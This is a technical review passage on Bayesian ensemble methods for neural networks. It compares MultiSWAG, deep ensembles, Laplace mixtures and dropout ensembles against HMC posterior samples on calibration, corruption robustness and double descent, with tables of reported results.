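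The ensemble in this example consists of basin centres, as in MultiSWA. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble are endpoints of SGD runs and may lie away from the centres. If they are scattered like draws from the SWAG Gaussians, their disagreement already includes some of the local spread, and MultiSWAG's expected variance exceeds the deep ensemble's by only v/K, where v is the local variance and K is the number of members. With v = 0.5, the difference is 0.17 for three members and 0.05 for ten, so the advantage of local sampling should shrink as the ensemble grows.

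### Corrupted photographs

Wilson and Izmailov tested the three kinds of ensemble on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. They used 16 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The networks trained only on clean images, so the test measures how well their confidence adjusts as images become harder to recognise.

All the networks were PreResNet-20s. In Wilson and Izmailov's code, the SWAG runs last 300 epochs, start at a learning rate of 0.1, and collect snapshots from epoch 161 at a learning rate of 0.01. They drew 20 networks from each SWAG Gaussian, so with ten training runs MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks, while MultiSWA and the deep ensemble averaged ten each.

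The results, which the paper plots as curves of negative log-likelihood against the number of training runs, depended on both the number of runs and the severity:

| | Few training runs | Many training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | MultiSWAG and MultiSWA better than the deep ensemble | Smaller differences |
| Severe blur | MultiSWAG and MultiSWA better than the deep ensemble | MultiSWAG still clearly better than both |

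The table covers Gaussian blur, and trends were similar for most other corruptions. With ten runs and all corruption types combined, MultiSWAG had the best log-likelihood, followed by MultiSWA. MultiSWAG also had the lowest calibration error on the more severe corruptions.

MultiSWA does no local sampling, so its advantage over the deep ensemble must come from its changed training schedule and weight averaging, which give each member a better position in its basin. Only the difference between MultiSWAG and MultiSWA measures the value of the local spread, and that difference was largest on badly damaged images.

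Part of the reason may be that log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 and additional draws raise the average to 0.01, the negative log-likelihood for that image falls by 2.3, though the predicted class may still be wrong. A reviewer of the Wilson and Izmailov paper asked whether MultiSWAG recognised more of the damaged images or was just less certain about them, and requested accuracy curves to match the log-likelihood plots. The reviewer also noted that for some noise corruptions MultiSWAG's gap to the deep ensemble was small with ten members, which is consistent with the v/K argument, and asked for results on the undamaged test set to rule out that MultiSWAG gained robustness by doing worse on ordinary images.

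These findings date from 2020 and come from one small network and one dataset. Later studies have compared ensembles with and without local spread under more controlled conditions.

### Double descent

The other main test concerned double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model grows. The rise typically occurs around the size at which a network can just fit all its training labels, and it is larger when some of those labels are wrong.

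Wilson and Izmailov argue that a Bayesian model average with a reasonable prior should not behave this way. A larger model can represent more explanations, but the posterior weights them by plausibility, so the extra flexibility should not hurt. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 10% or 20% of the labels randomly reshuffled. MultiSWAG combined five SWAG models for the original labels and the 10% reshuffle, and ten for the 20% reshuffle, again with 20 draws from each model.

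Ordinary SGD networks showed double descent, most strongly with reshuffled labels. A single SWAG model reduced the rise in error, but the rise was still clear with 20% of labels reshuffled. MultiSWAG's error and negative log-likelihood both fell steadily as the networks got wider. With 20% of labels reshuffled, adding SWAG models to the mixture also gradually eliminated the rise.

The published comparison of SGD, SWAG and MultiSWAG leaves open whether the local Gaussians were necessary, because it has no plain deep ensemble. When reviewers asked for one, Wilson and Izmailov gave these results for a deep ensemble in one of the settings:

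| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

(Their response labels the figures as errors, but a reviewer took them to be accuracies, which better explains why they rise with width.) The deep ensemble also improved steadily, apart from a drop of 0.1 points at width 25. The reviewer estimated from the plots that MultiSWAG was about one point more accurate at the larger widths. Averaging over separate runs therefore seems to have removed most of the double descent on its own, and the local spread added a modest improvement.

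The experiment is also weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation. Networks that can barely fit wrong labels may do so in very different ways depending on their random initialization. Averaging any set of erratic predictors cancels some of their errors, whether or not the average resembles the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov cite work in which carefully tuned weight decay reduced double descent without averaging.

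MultiSWAG with ten runs takes about ten times as much training as one network of the same width, and 200 times as much computation per prediction. The reviewer asked whether one larger network would be a better use of the same resources. The double descent curves don't show whether it would, because they compare methods at equal width rather than equal computation.

### Equal weights and separate fits

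The mixture gives every basin a weight of 1/K, regardless of how much posterior mass the basin holds. In the example with predictions of 2, 5 and 8, suppose the basins held 80%, 10% and 10% of the posterior mass. The correct mean would be 2.9 and the correct variance 4.19, so MultiSWAG's mean of 5 and variance of 6.5 would both be too high.

One reviewer asked whether estimated mixture weights would work better than equal ones. The weights that Egéa and colleagues derived for mixtures of Laplace approximations depend on the height and volume of each peak, and SWAG estimates volume poorly because its width depends on the learning rate. The errors also multiply across dimensions. In a network with a million parameters, overestimating each standard deviation by 1% in one basin but not in another would change the ratio of their estimated masses by a factor of about e^10,000. Practically all the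 mixture weight would then go to one basin, a collapse to a single mode that equal weights at least avoid.

Wilson and Izmailov write that a neural network's posterior is too complex for any current sampler to cover reasonably, and that the aim should be a good estimate of the Bayesian model average. They do not claim that the mixture matches the posterior accurately. They had no HMC reference for the image classifiers, so they judged MultiSWAG by its test scores.

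The fits are separate, so the K training runs can proceed on different machines, and a user can add another later without refitting the rest. But if two runs learn nearly the same function, that function gets a share of 2/K, and nothing pushes the Gaussians apart to prevent this.

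## Controlled comparisons of ensembles with and without local spread

If the members of a deep ensemble already vary in much the same way as draws from SWAG Gaussians, local sampling should add less as the ensemble grows. Its advantage did shrink in experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, and with ten or more members, plain deep ensembles usually predicted ordinary test data better than ensembles with local spread around each member.

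### One set of networks for every method

Jordahn and colleagues trained each architecture 30 times from different random starts, then added local spread to the trained networks. Every method used the same training runs, so none could perform better just because its training had found better modes.

The experiments used wide ResNets to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For SST-2, which contains sentences labelled as positive or negative, they used a small transformer trained from scratch. For QM9, they used a graph neural network to predict the energy of small molecules.

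The comparison added local spread with SWAG and two last-layer methods. The first last-layer method is a Laplace approximation, and the second uses a normalising flow, trained by minimising KL(q || p), to transform the Laplace Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. Because SWAG also moves each member's centre, the comparison included ensembles of SWAG means without sampling (SWA).

For each ensemble size (2, 5, 10 and 20), Jordahn and colleagues drew 30 random combinations from the 30 networks. Each ensemble with local spread averaged 200 weight draws. Any two ensembles of 20 from a pool of 30 share at least ten networks, so the small variation among the large ensembles understates how much ensembles from new training runs would vary.

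The local spread was tuned separately for each network. For SWAG, 21 learning rates were tried on each of the 30 networks, and the one with the best validation log-likelihood was kept. The prior width for the last-layer methods was tuned by the same criterion.

### The reversal at about ten members

The results on CIFAR-100 show the pattern most clearly. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better):

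| Members | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.805 |

SWAG improved a single network by 0.062 but made an ensemble of 20 worse by 0.017. With 20 members, all five methods had accuracies between 79.1% and 79.4%, so they differed almost entirely in their predicted probabilities.

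To combine the datasets, Jordahn and colleagues ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 on log-likelihood and averaged the ranks:

| Members | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

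Plain networks went from last place to first, and they also ranked first on calibration error with 10 and 20 members.

The ranks do not show how large the differences were, and some were negligible. On SST-2, plain ensembles of 20 and both last-layer methods had the same log-likelihood to three decimals. QM9 was an exception to the pattern because SWAG and the flow still beat the plain ensemble with 20 members. But SWA did better than either, so sampling around the mean does not explain SWAG's advantage on that dataset.

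Dropout ensembles also beat plain ones on SST-2 and QM9 at every size. But dropout changes how the members are trained, and Jordahn and colleagues suspect that these ensembles did better simply because their members were better regularised.

### What the ablations rule out

Sampling noise doesn't explain the reversal. With 200 draws, each member of a 20-member ensemble with local spread gets only ten, but Jordahn and colleagues varied the number of draws and found that performance had levelled off by 200 for every method and dataset.

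Random sampling could also give some members more draws than others. The main experiments prevented this by taking the same number from each member. Without this stratification, nearly all the ensembles did slightly worse.

Equal mixture weights could also be at fault, because the basins may hold different amounts of posterior mass. Jordahn and colleagues fitted the weights to validation data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the fitted weights were almost uniform. On CIFAR-10 their entropy was 99.997% of its maximum, which in an ensemble of 20 would put a typical weight within about 1.3% of an equal share. Weights fitted freely to 2,000 validation images would normally vary more than that by chance, so the optimisation may have stayed close to its starting point. The test also measures how useful each member is for prediction, which can differ from the posterior mass of its basin.

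The most informative ablation multiplied the covariance of every Gaussian by a factor between 0.001 and 1. At the lower end, the Laplace ensemble becomes the plain ensemble, and the SWAG ensemble becomes an ensemble of SWAG means. In nearly every case, some factor below 1 gave a better log-likelihood than the original covariance. For SWAG ensembles with five or ten members on CIFAR-10, an intermediate factor beat both the plain ensemble and the unscaled SWAG ensemble.

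The Gaussian width that was best for single networks was therefore too large for an ensemble. A little local spread can still help, but Jordahn and colleagues compared the widths on the test data, so a user who had to choose the width beforehand might gain less.

The flow results make it less likely that the Gaussian shape was the problem. If it were, a more flexible distribution should have helped, but on CIFAR-100 the flow made ensembles of 20 worse, and a longer flow made them worse still. On QM9, longer flows did help. Both last-layer methods ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers, so a better approximation of the whole network's posterior could behave differently.

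### Moving the centre without sampling

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller ResNet, ensembles of 20 had a negative log-likelihood of 0.134 with SWA, 0.139 with plain networks and 0.143 with SWAG. Moving to the mean of the snapshots (SWA) improved on plain networks, but sampling around that mean (SWAG) made the result worse than theirs. With the larger ResNet, however, SWA was the worst of the three. Jordahn and colleagues chose separate learning rates for SWA and SWAG, so a SWAG Gaussian was not always centred on the corresponding SWA network.

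Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, had found something similar with a simpler method. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and built ensembles of up to 16 members, repeating each experiment five times. In one version, every run ended with ten epochs at a small constant learning rate. They then compared averaging the predictions of all ten snapshots from this phase with using only the last one.

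The extra epochs improved the Brier score considerably for two of the architectures. But using ten snapshots from each run gave almost the same score as using one, so almost all of the benefit came from better solutions rather than from variation around them.

Holodnak and Wollaber also tried variational inference and HMC on the last layer only. Both did about as well as ordinary training, except that HMC improved ResNet20 ensembles and worsened one type of VGG13 ensemble. They conclude that these simple methods fail to produce varied functions within a mode, and leave open whether other methods could. A larger learning rate might have moved the snapshots further apart.

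In their tests, adding members always improved the Brier score, but calibration error was sometimes lowest with about three members and rose beyond that.

### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a reason for such a rise. An ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability. Any member that predicts a different class assigns the ensemble's class a lower probability than its own, so the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than that, so its confidence is too low.

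Take three classifiers that choose between two classes. Each is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, so all three are calibrated. Suppose their errors are independent:

| | Share of inputs | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Two agree | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| Overall | 100% | 70.4% | 89.6% |

When two of the three members agree, the average probability of the class they predict is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, although that class is correct 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble's confidence is 19.2 percentage points too low.

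Now suppose each member is 95% confident but still right only 80% of the time. The ensemble's average confidence rises to 80.6%, and the gap falls to 9.0 points. In this case, overconfident members make a better calibrated ensemble than calibrated ones do. Real networks share many of their errors, which narrows the gap. If three calibrated members made identical predictions, their ensemble would also be calibrated, but no more accurate than one of them.

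Wu and Gales prove a version of this trade-off. If average confidence over the whole dataset matches accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble's accuracy cannot exceed the members' average accuracy. They also trained ensembles of four architectures on CIFAR-100. For the three whose calibration curves they plotted, calibrating the members made the ensemble underconfident.

Their remedy is to average first and then apply temperature scaling to the combined prediction, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. For an ensemble of wide ResNets, this lowered the calibration error from 3.2% to 1.8%. Using six temperatures, chosen according to how confident the ensemble was, lowered it to 1.2%. But calibration error is a risky target, because reducing it can worsen the likelihood. For one of the DenseNet ensembles, a single temperature reduced calibration error from 2.5% to 1.8%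 but raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.670 to 0.685.

Jordahn and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain their own results. By choosing the width of each Gaussian for the best validation log-likelihood, they had in effect calibrated each member separately. Averaging then lowered the confidence a second time. Their calibration errors on CIFAR-100 fit this account:

| Members | Plain | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
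|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 7.9% | 8.2% |

The plain networks started with a large calibration error, but combining two of them was enough to remove it. The SWAG and Laplace models started with a small error, which grew with every increase in ensemble size. These figures do not show whether confidence was too high or too low, and Jordahn and colleagues leave joint tuning of the members to future work. Temperature scaling after averaging would be a direct test. If it removed the plain ensemble's advantage, the local spread would have done no harm beyond lowering confidence.

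### Signed errors and the HMC reference

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) measured signed calibration error, the average accuracy minus the average confidence, which is positive when a model is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, they compared single models and ensembles built with several methods, all using ResNet-20. They also compared the predictions with those from existing HMC samples, using total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of class probabilities.

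| Method | Signed error, one model | Signed error, ensemble | Negative log-likelihood, one model | Negative log-likelihood, ensemble | Ensemble's distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −4.5% | +0.3% | 0.296 | 0.174 | 0.144 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −4.0% | +0.7% | 0.282 | 0.174 | 0.142 |
| Mean-field | −4.6% | +1.8% | 0.387 | 0.228 | 0.122 |
| Dropout | +0.7% | +3.1% | 0.216 | 0.186 | 0.116 |
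| SWAG | +4.2% | +9.9% | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.107 |

Averaging moved every method towards underconfidence, by 2.4 to 6.4 points. For plain networks, this almost exactly cancelled the initial overconfidence. SWAG was already underconfident, and MultiSWAG had an average confidence of about 84% for an accuracy of 94%. Its log-likelihood was slightly worse than that of a single SWAG model.

MultiSWAG also did worse than the plain ensemble on moderately corrupted images, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.556 against 0.518 at the third of five severity levels. Wilson and Izmailov found the opposite on corrupted versions of the same dataset. A likely reason is that the SWAG Gaussians in this study were too wide, since even a single Gaussian made the predictions underconfident.

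Yet MultiSWAG's predictions were the closest to HMC's, tied with those of an ensemble built with another variational method. Even a single SWAG model, at 0.130, was closer than the plain ensemble. Local spread therefore moved the predictions towards HMC's but made the test score worse. This is possible because HMC's predictions were underconfident by 6.8 points and less accurate than the plain ensemble's, at 90.3% against 94.4%.

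MultiSWAG may be close to HMC partly because both are underconfident. MultiSWAG chose the same class as HMC on 92.7% of the images, and the plain ensemble did on 92.3%, so MultiSWAG and the plain ensemble differed mainly in their confidence. Seligmann and colleagues also note that critics doubt whether these HMC samples represent the posterior faithfully.

### Unfamiliar data and its price

Lower confidence is more useful on inputs that do not resemble the training data. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, at least one form of local spread improved detection of such inputs over the plain ensemble at every ensemble size, as measured by AUROC, but the improvement was very small with 10 or 20 members. At those sizes, the improvement usually came with a worse log-likelihood on ordinary test data, and the best method varied between datasets.

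Earlier evidence for local spread came largely from this kind of test. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, added a last-layer Laplace approximation to each member of an ensemble of five. Instead of sampling, they used a formula that divides each output of the network, before it becomes a probability, by

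√(1 + πv/8),

where v is the variance of that output under the Gaussian. If a network's outputs for two classes are 4 and 0, its confidence is 98.2%. With v = 8 for both outputs, the formula lowers it to 87.7%. This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, and v tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs.

They also proved that the method limits overconfidence far from the data. The confidence of an ordinary ReLU network can approach 100% as an input is scaled up indefinitely. With a Gaussian over the last layer, confidence stays below a fixed limit, and a wider Gaussian lowers that limit. The result also holds for a mixture of such Gaussians.

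For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the AUROC in percent for three kinds of unfamiliar photographs, along with the average confidence on ordinary test images:

| Method | House numbers | Scenes | CIFAR-100 | Confidence on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| One SWAG model | 91.6 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 96.1 |
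| MultiSWAG | 95.6 | 95.6 | 91.1 | 94.5 |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | 96.2 | 96.9 | 92.0 | 93.8 |

The mixture was best on all three, beating the plain ensemble by 0.7 to 0.9 points, while MultiSWAG did about as well as the plain ensemble. The mixture took 4.0 seconds to predict the test set, compared with 3.8 for the plain ensemble and 114 for MultiSWAG.

These results are compatible with the later ones. Eschenhagen and colleagues set the width of the Gaussians by choosing the weakest prior that still met thresholds for average confidence and Brier score on validation data. This made the local spread as wide as possible without hurting ordinary predictions too much. Such tuning favours the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but it also causes some loss of confidence on familiar ones.

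They kept the mixture weights equal, reporting that the estimated evidence hardly varied between members. Equal weights are justified only if these estimates are extremely close, because a difference of 5 in log evidence would give one of two members more than 99% of the weight.

### Shifted data and fine-tuned networks

Seligmann and colleagues also tested the methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data come from other places, times or people than the training data:

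- PovertyMap: estimating the wealth of an area from satellite images.
- iWildCam: recognising 182 animal species in photographs from camera traps.
- FMoW: classifying buildings and land use in satellite images.
- RxRx1: identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received.
- CivilComments: detecting toxic comments.
- Amazon: predicting star ratings from product reviews.

On the four image datasets, ensembles were generally more accurate than single models, and adding local spread to the members improved accuracy only slightly further. Local spread usually improved calibration too, which makes sense if even a plain ensemble is overconfident on shifted data. On the image classification tasks, however, MultiSWAG was more overconfident than the plain ensemble, so its underconfidence on CIFAR-10 is not a fixed property of the method.

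Among the single-mode methods, most of the variational ones were much less accurate than ordinary training on RxRx1, and the Laplace approximation lost accuracy on both RxRx1 and FMoW. Drawing more samples from the Laplace approximation barely helped, so Seligmann and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to the approximation itself.

On the two text datasets, an ensemble was no more accurate than one of its members, whichever method had produced them. Every model there started from the same pretrained transformer, DistilBERT. Mean-field inference on the last layer gave the best accuracy, although on the review dataset it was more overconfident than ordinary fine-tuning.

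Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members converged to the same mode because they started from the same weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their image classification ensembles improved accuracy even though the members also shared a pretrained starting point and initially differed only in the last layer. The number of training steps was also similar, at 84,000 for the toxic comments and 97,000 for the camera traps. The cause may be the text tasks or DistilBERT, the only transformer they tested.

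### MultiSWAG on a language model

In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied MultiSWAG to the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some of the layers. The SWAG Gaussians covered only these matrices, which kept memory use manageable. The ensembles had five members each and answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

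The table shows the results on the hardest of the four, the Challenge set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 57.8% | 1.14 | 30.3% | 0.58 |
| Plain ensemble | 57.6% | 1.08 | 5.3% | 0.56 |
| One SWA model | 63.5% | 1.87 | 27.9% | 0.63 |
| MultiSWA | 67.3% | 1.19 | 14.9% | 0.50 |
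| One SWAG model | 62.3% | 1.12 | 10.9% | 0.53 |
| MultiSWAG | 66.5% | 0.91 | 4.9% | 0.47 |

(The calibration error of the single model varied enormously between runs, with a standard error of 19.4 points.)

MultiSWAG was 2.4 to 8.9 points more accurate than the plain ensemble on all four datasets. MultiSWA did about equally well without sampling, so the gain came from averaging weights within each run and then combining the runs. Combining ordinary runs hardly changed the accuracy, much as with DistilBERT. Onal and colleagues attribute the gain to exploring several basins, but these scores alone cannot show that the runs ended in different basins.

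Local sampling improved the probabilities on the Challenge set, lowering the five-member ensemble's negative log-likelihood from 1.19 to 0.91, but it also reduced accuracy by 0.8 points. Local spread had the opposite effect on large image ensembles, and the confidence of the members probably explains the difference. The SWA models were so poorly calibrated that averaging five of them still left a calibration error of 14.9%, which sampling could then reduce. Temperature scaling might have produced much of the same improvement, as it did for SWA on CIFAR-100.

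Unlike with unfamiliar photographs, plain ensembles were better than MultiSWAG at detecting unfamiliar questions. When models were trained on one of the four datasets, plain ensembles better distinguished its questions from those of other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.95 for law questions and 0.86 against 0.78 for computer science questions. On the easier set of the reasoning benchmark, the AUROC was 0.94 for the plain ensemble, 0.92 for MultiSWAG and 0.78 for a single model. Averaging the members' separate uncertainties, which ignores disagreement between them, also gave the plain ensemble 0.94, so disagreement does not explain its advantage over a single model.

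## Checks against samples from the posterior

A high test score does not show that a method approximates the posterior accurately, because an approximation can predict better than the posterior itself. The posterior depends on a prior, an architecture and a noise model, and if any of these suits the data badly, departing from the posterior may improve the predictions. In the comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, MultiSWAG came closer to HMC's predictions than a plain ensemble did, but scored worse on the test images. To judge how closely a method approximates the posterior, we need samples from the posterior itself.

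HMC produces them by treating the weights w as the position of a moving particle with potential energy

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w).

The evidence does not appear in U, so the sampler does not have to compute it. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum m and follows its motion through many small steps, in which the gradient of U changes the momentum and the momentum changes the position. Exact motion would conserve the total energy H = U(w) + ½‖m‖². Finite steps do not quite conserve it, so the sampler accepts the endpoint with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)) and otherwise stays where it was. This Metropolis correction removes the error from the finite steps, and a chain that runs long enough then samples the exact posterior. The method takes a lot of computation because every small step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

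### The toy regression

In their regression problem with gaps in the data, Wilson and Izmailov measured closeness to HMC by the Wasserstein distance at each input, averaged over the inputs. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between matching entries after sorting both samples. If the reference predicts 2, 5 and 8 and an approximation predicts 4.9, 5 and 5.1, the distance is 1.93, even though the means agree.

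By this measure, adding networks to the ensemble helped far more than drawing more samples from the mean-field Gaussian. Extra samples only approximate the same Gaussian more closely, so they cannot correct its shape or position.

Each of the 200 HMC chains started from a network trained for 3,000 steps and ran for 2,000 steps. The model assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.02, but the data's was 0.1. Underestimating the noise fivefold makes differences in squared error count 25 times as much in the log-likelihood, which deepens the low-probability regions between modes. Many chains may therefore have stayed near the mode where they started. If so, the HMC reference weighted the modes by how often training reached them, just as the ensemble did. The experiment is good evidence that the ensemble's range of functions was about right, but weaker evidence that it gave each function the right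 probability.

### HMC on full-size networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports HMC runs on much larger networks, with the work split across 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The networks were a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a model with convolutional and recurrent layers that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

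They changed the ResNet to give it a well-defined posterior. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a method that normalises each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood.

A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain that moves only a short way in each iteration produces nearly identical successive samples. If the target is a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, the simulated particle oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, πα/2, its position depends only on the random momentum, so successive samples are independent. Izmailov and colleagues used this trajectory length and took α from the prior, because most weights varied about as widely under the posterior as under the prior.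 With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 passes through the training images, or about an hour.

The HMC run used three chains, keeping 240 samples from each after discarding the first 50. This took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. Sampling took less computation on the film reviews, where each sample needed 24,836 passes and 105 seconds. HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than the deep ensemble on both datasets.

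### The R-hat diagnostic

No test can prove that a chain has converged, but if several chains give different answers, at least some of them have not. The R-hat diagnostic compares the differences between chains with the variation within them. Take some quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability. Let W be its average variance within a chain, and let V be the variance of the chains' means. For M long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues used is approximately

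R-hat ≈ 1 + ((M + 1)/M) × V/W.

R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. If the chains explore the same distribution, their means are similar and R-hat is close to 1. Chains stuck in separate regions have different means and little internal variation, which makes R-hat large.

About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had low R-hats, but some had very high ones, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. Reordered hidden units could explain some of this difference without affecting the predictions.

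The threshold of 1.1 is fairly lenient for predictions that vary a lot within a chain. For some test images, the probability that a single chain gave the correct class swung between near 1 and near 0. A chain that spent about half its time at each extreme would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Three such chains with average predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would have an R-hat of only 1.05, even though the lowest and highest averages differed by 20 percentage points.

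### How close the cheaper methods came

Izmailov and colleagues then compared HMC with methods that need less computation, using two measures. The first, agreement, is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. The second is the total variation distance that Seligmann and colleagues also used, averaged over images. The methods included stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient steps on small batches so that the weights approximately sample the posterior. They also included a version of SGLD with momentum and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls.

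| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
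| Cyclical sampler with momentum | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined, which gives a rough limit on how close a method can be expected to get. The deep ensemble closed about two thirds of the gap in total variation between a single network and that limit, and mean-field inference closed just under half. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble was closer to HMC than SGLD was by total variation, but their figures show the reverse, with the ensemble at 0.115 and SGLD at 0.110. On corrupted images, the ensemble did agree with HMC more often than SGLD did.

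The ensemble also required much more computation than mean-field inference, which took about 800 passes through the data. The comparison does not show which method would be closer to the posterior samples with equal computation.

On corrupted images, a method's accuracy was a poor indicator of how closely it matched HMC. SGLD was the most accurate method in the table, but the cyclical sampler agreed with HMC more often. HMC was six percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble and no better than a single network. Sharpening the posterior by raising it to a power greater than 1 made HMC considerably more robust to image noise. The standard posterior may therefore be the wrong target for someone who mainly wants good predictions on shifted data.

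### One long chain and the picture of isolated peaks

When Izmailov and colleagues kept the total computation fixed, two or three HMC chains predicted only slightly better than a single longer chain. If the posterior consisted of isolated peaks, a single chain would stay on one of them and miss the functions on the others, so several chains should have predicted much better.

They conclude that the posterior contains connected regions that hold a wide variety of functions and that HMC can move through. To see the shape of one such region, they took three samples from the same chain, 50 iterations apart, and plotted the posterior density on the plane through them. The samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks, even though the chain had moved from one to the next. Peaks that look isolated in a two-dimensional slice can therefore be connected through other dimensions.

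Rossi and colleagues had already found low barriers between aligned variational solutions, which suggested that a Gaussian can miss useful variation even when no barrier separates it from that variation. The HMC chains support this. Separate random starts remain useful because ordinary training explores so little of a connected region, and a new start reaches another part of it with far less computation than an HMC chain.

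The strength of this evidence depends on whether the chains explored the posterior well, which Sharma and colleagues questioned in 2023. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler could miss regions that hold most of the probability. R-hat would not reveal such regions if all three chains missed them. The chains also appear to have differed, since one chain's predictions differed from those of the other two on 6% of ordinary test images and 14% of corrupted ones.

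In a separate regression test, two HMC chains gave almost identical predictions, but both started with weights close to zero (a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.1 under the prior). Chains that start so close together are less likely to reveal a barrier between modes.

### Dropout ensembles and MultiSWA against the same samples

*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) used the published HMC samples to test ensembles whose members were trained with dropout. Each ensemble had 50 members, and each dropout member made only one random pass per prediction, so all the ensembles took the same number of passes. The comparison also included MultiSWA.

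| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three HMC chains | 90.7% | – | – | 67.4% | – | – |
| Plain ensemble | 88.8% | 92.5% | 0.100 | 62.8% | 71.4% | 0.298 |
| MultiSWA | 88.5% | 92.3% | 0.116 | 61.9% | 70.3% | 0.313 |
| Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 94.1% | 0.080 | 68.5% | 77.2% | 0.222 |

On CIFAR-10, the dropout ensemble was about as close to HMC as one HMC chain was to the other two, so a better approximation would be hard to detect with these samples. MultiSWA was slightly further from HMC than the plain ensemble on both datasets, so moving each member to the middle of its basin did not bring the predictions closer to the posterior.

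Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout rates to match the HMC results, which gave dropout an advantage over the plain ensemble. They also tried several settings for MultiSWA and reported the one closest to HMC. Someone without an HMC reference could not tune either method this way.

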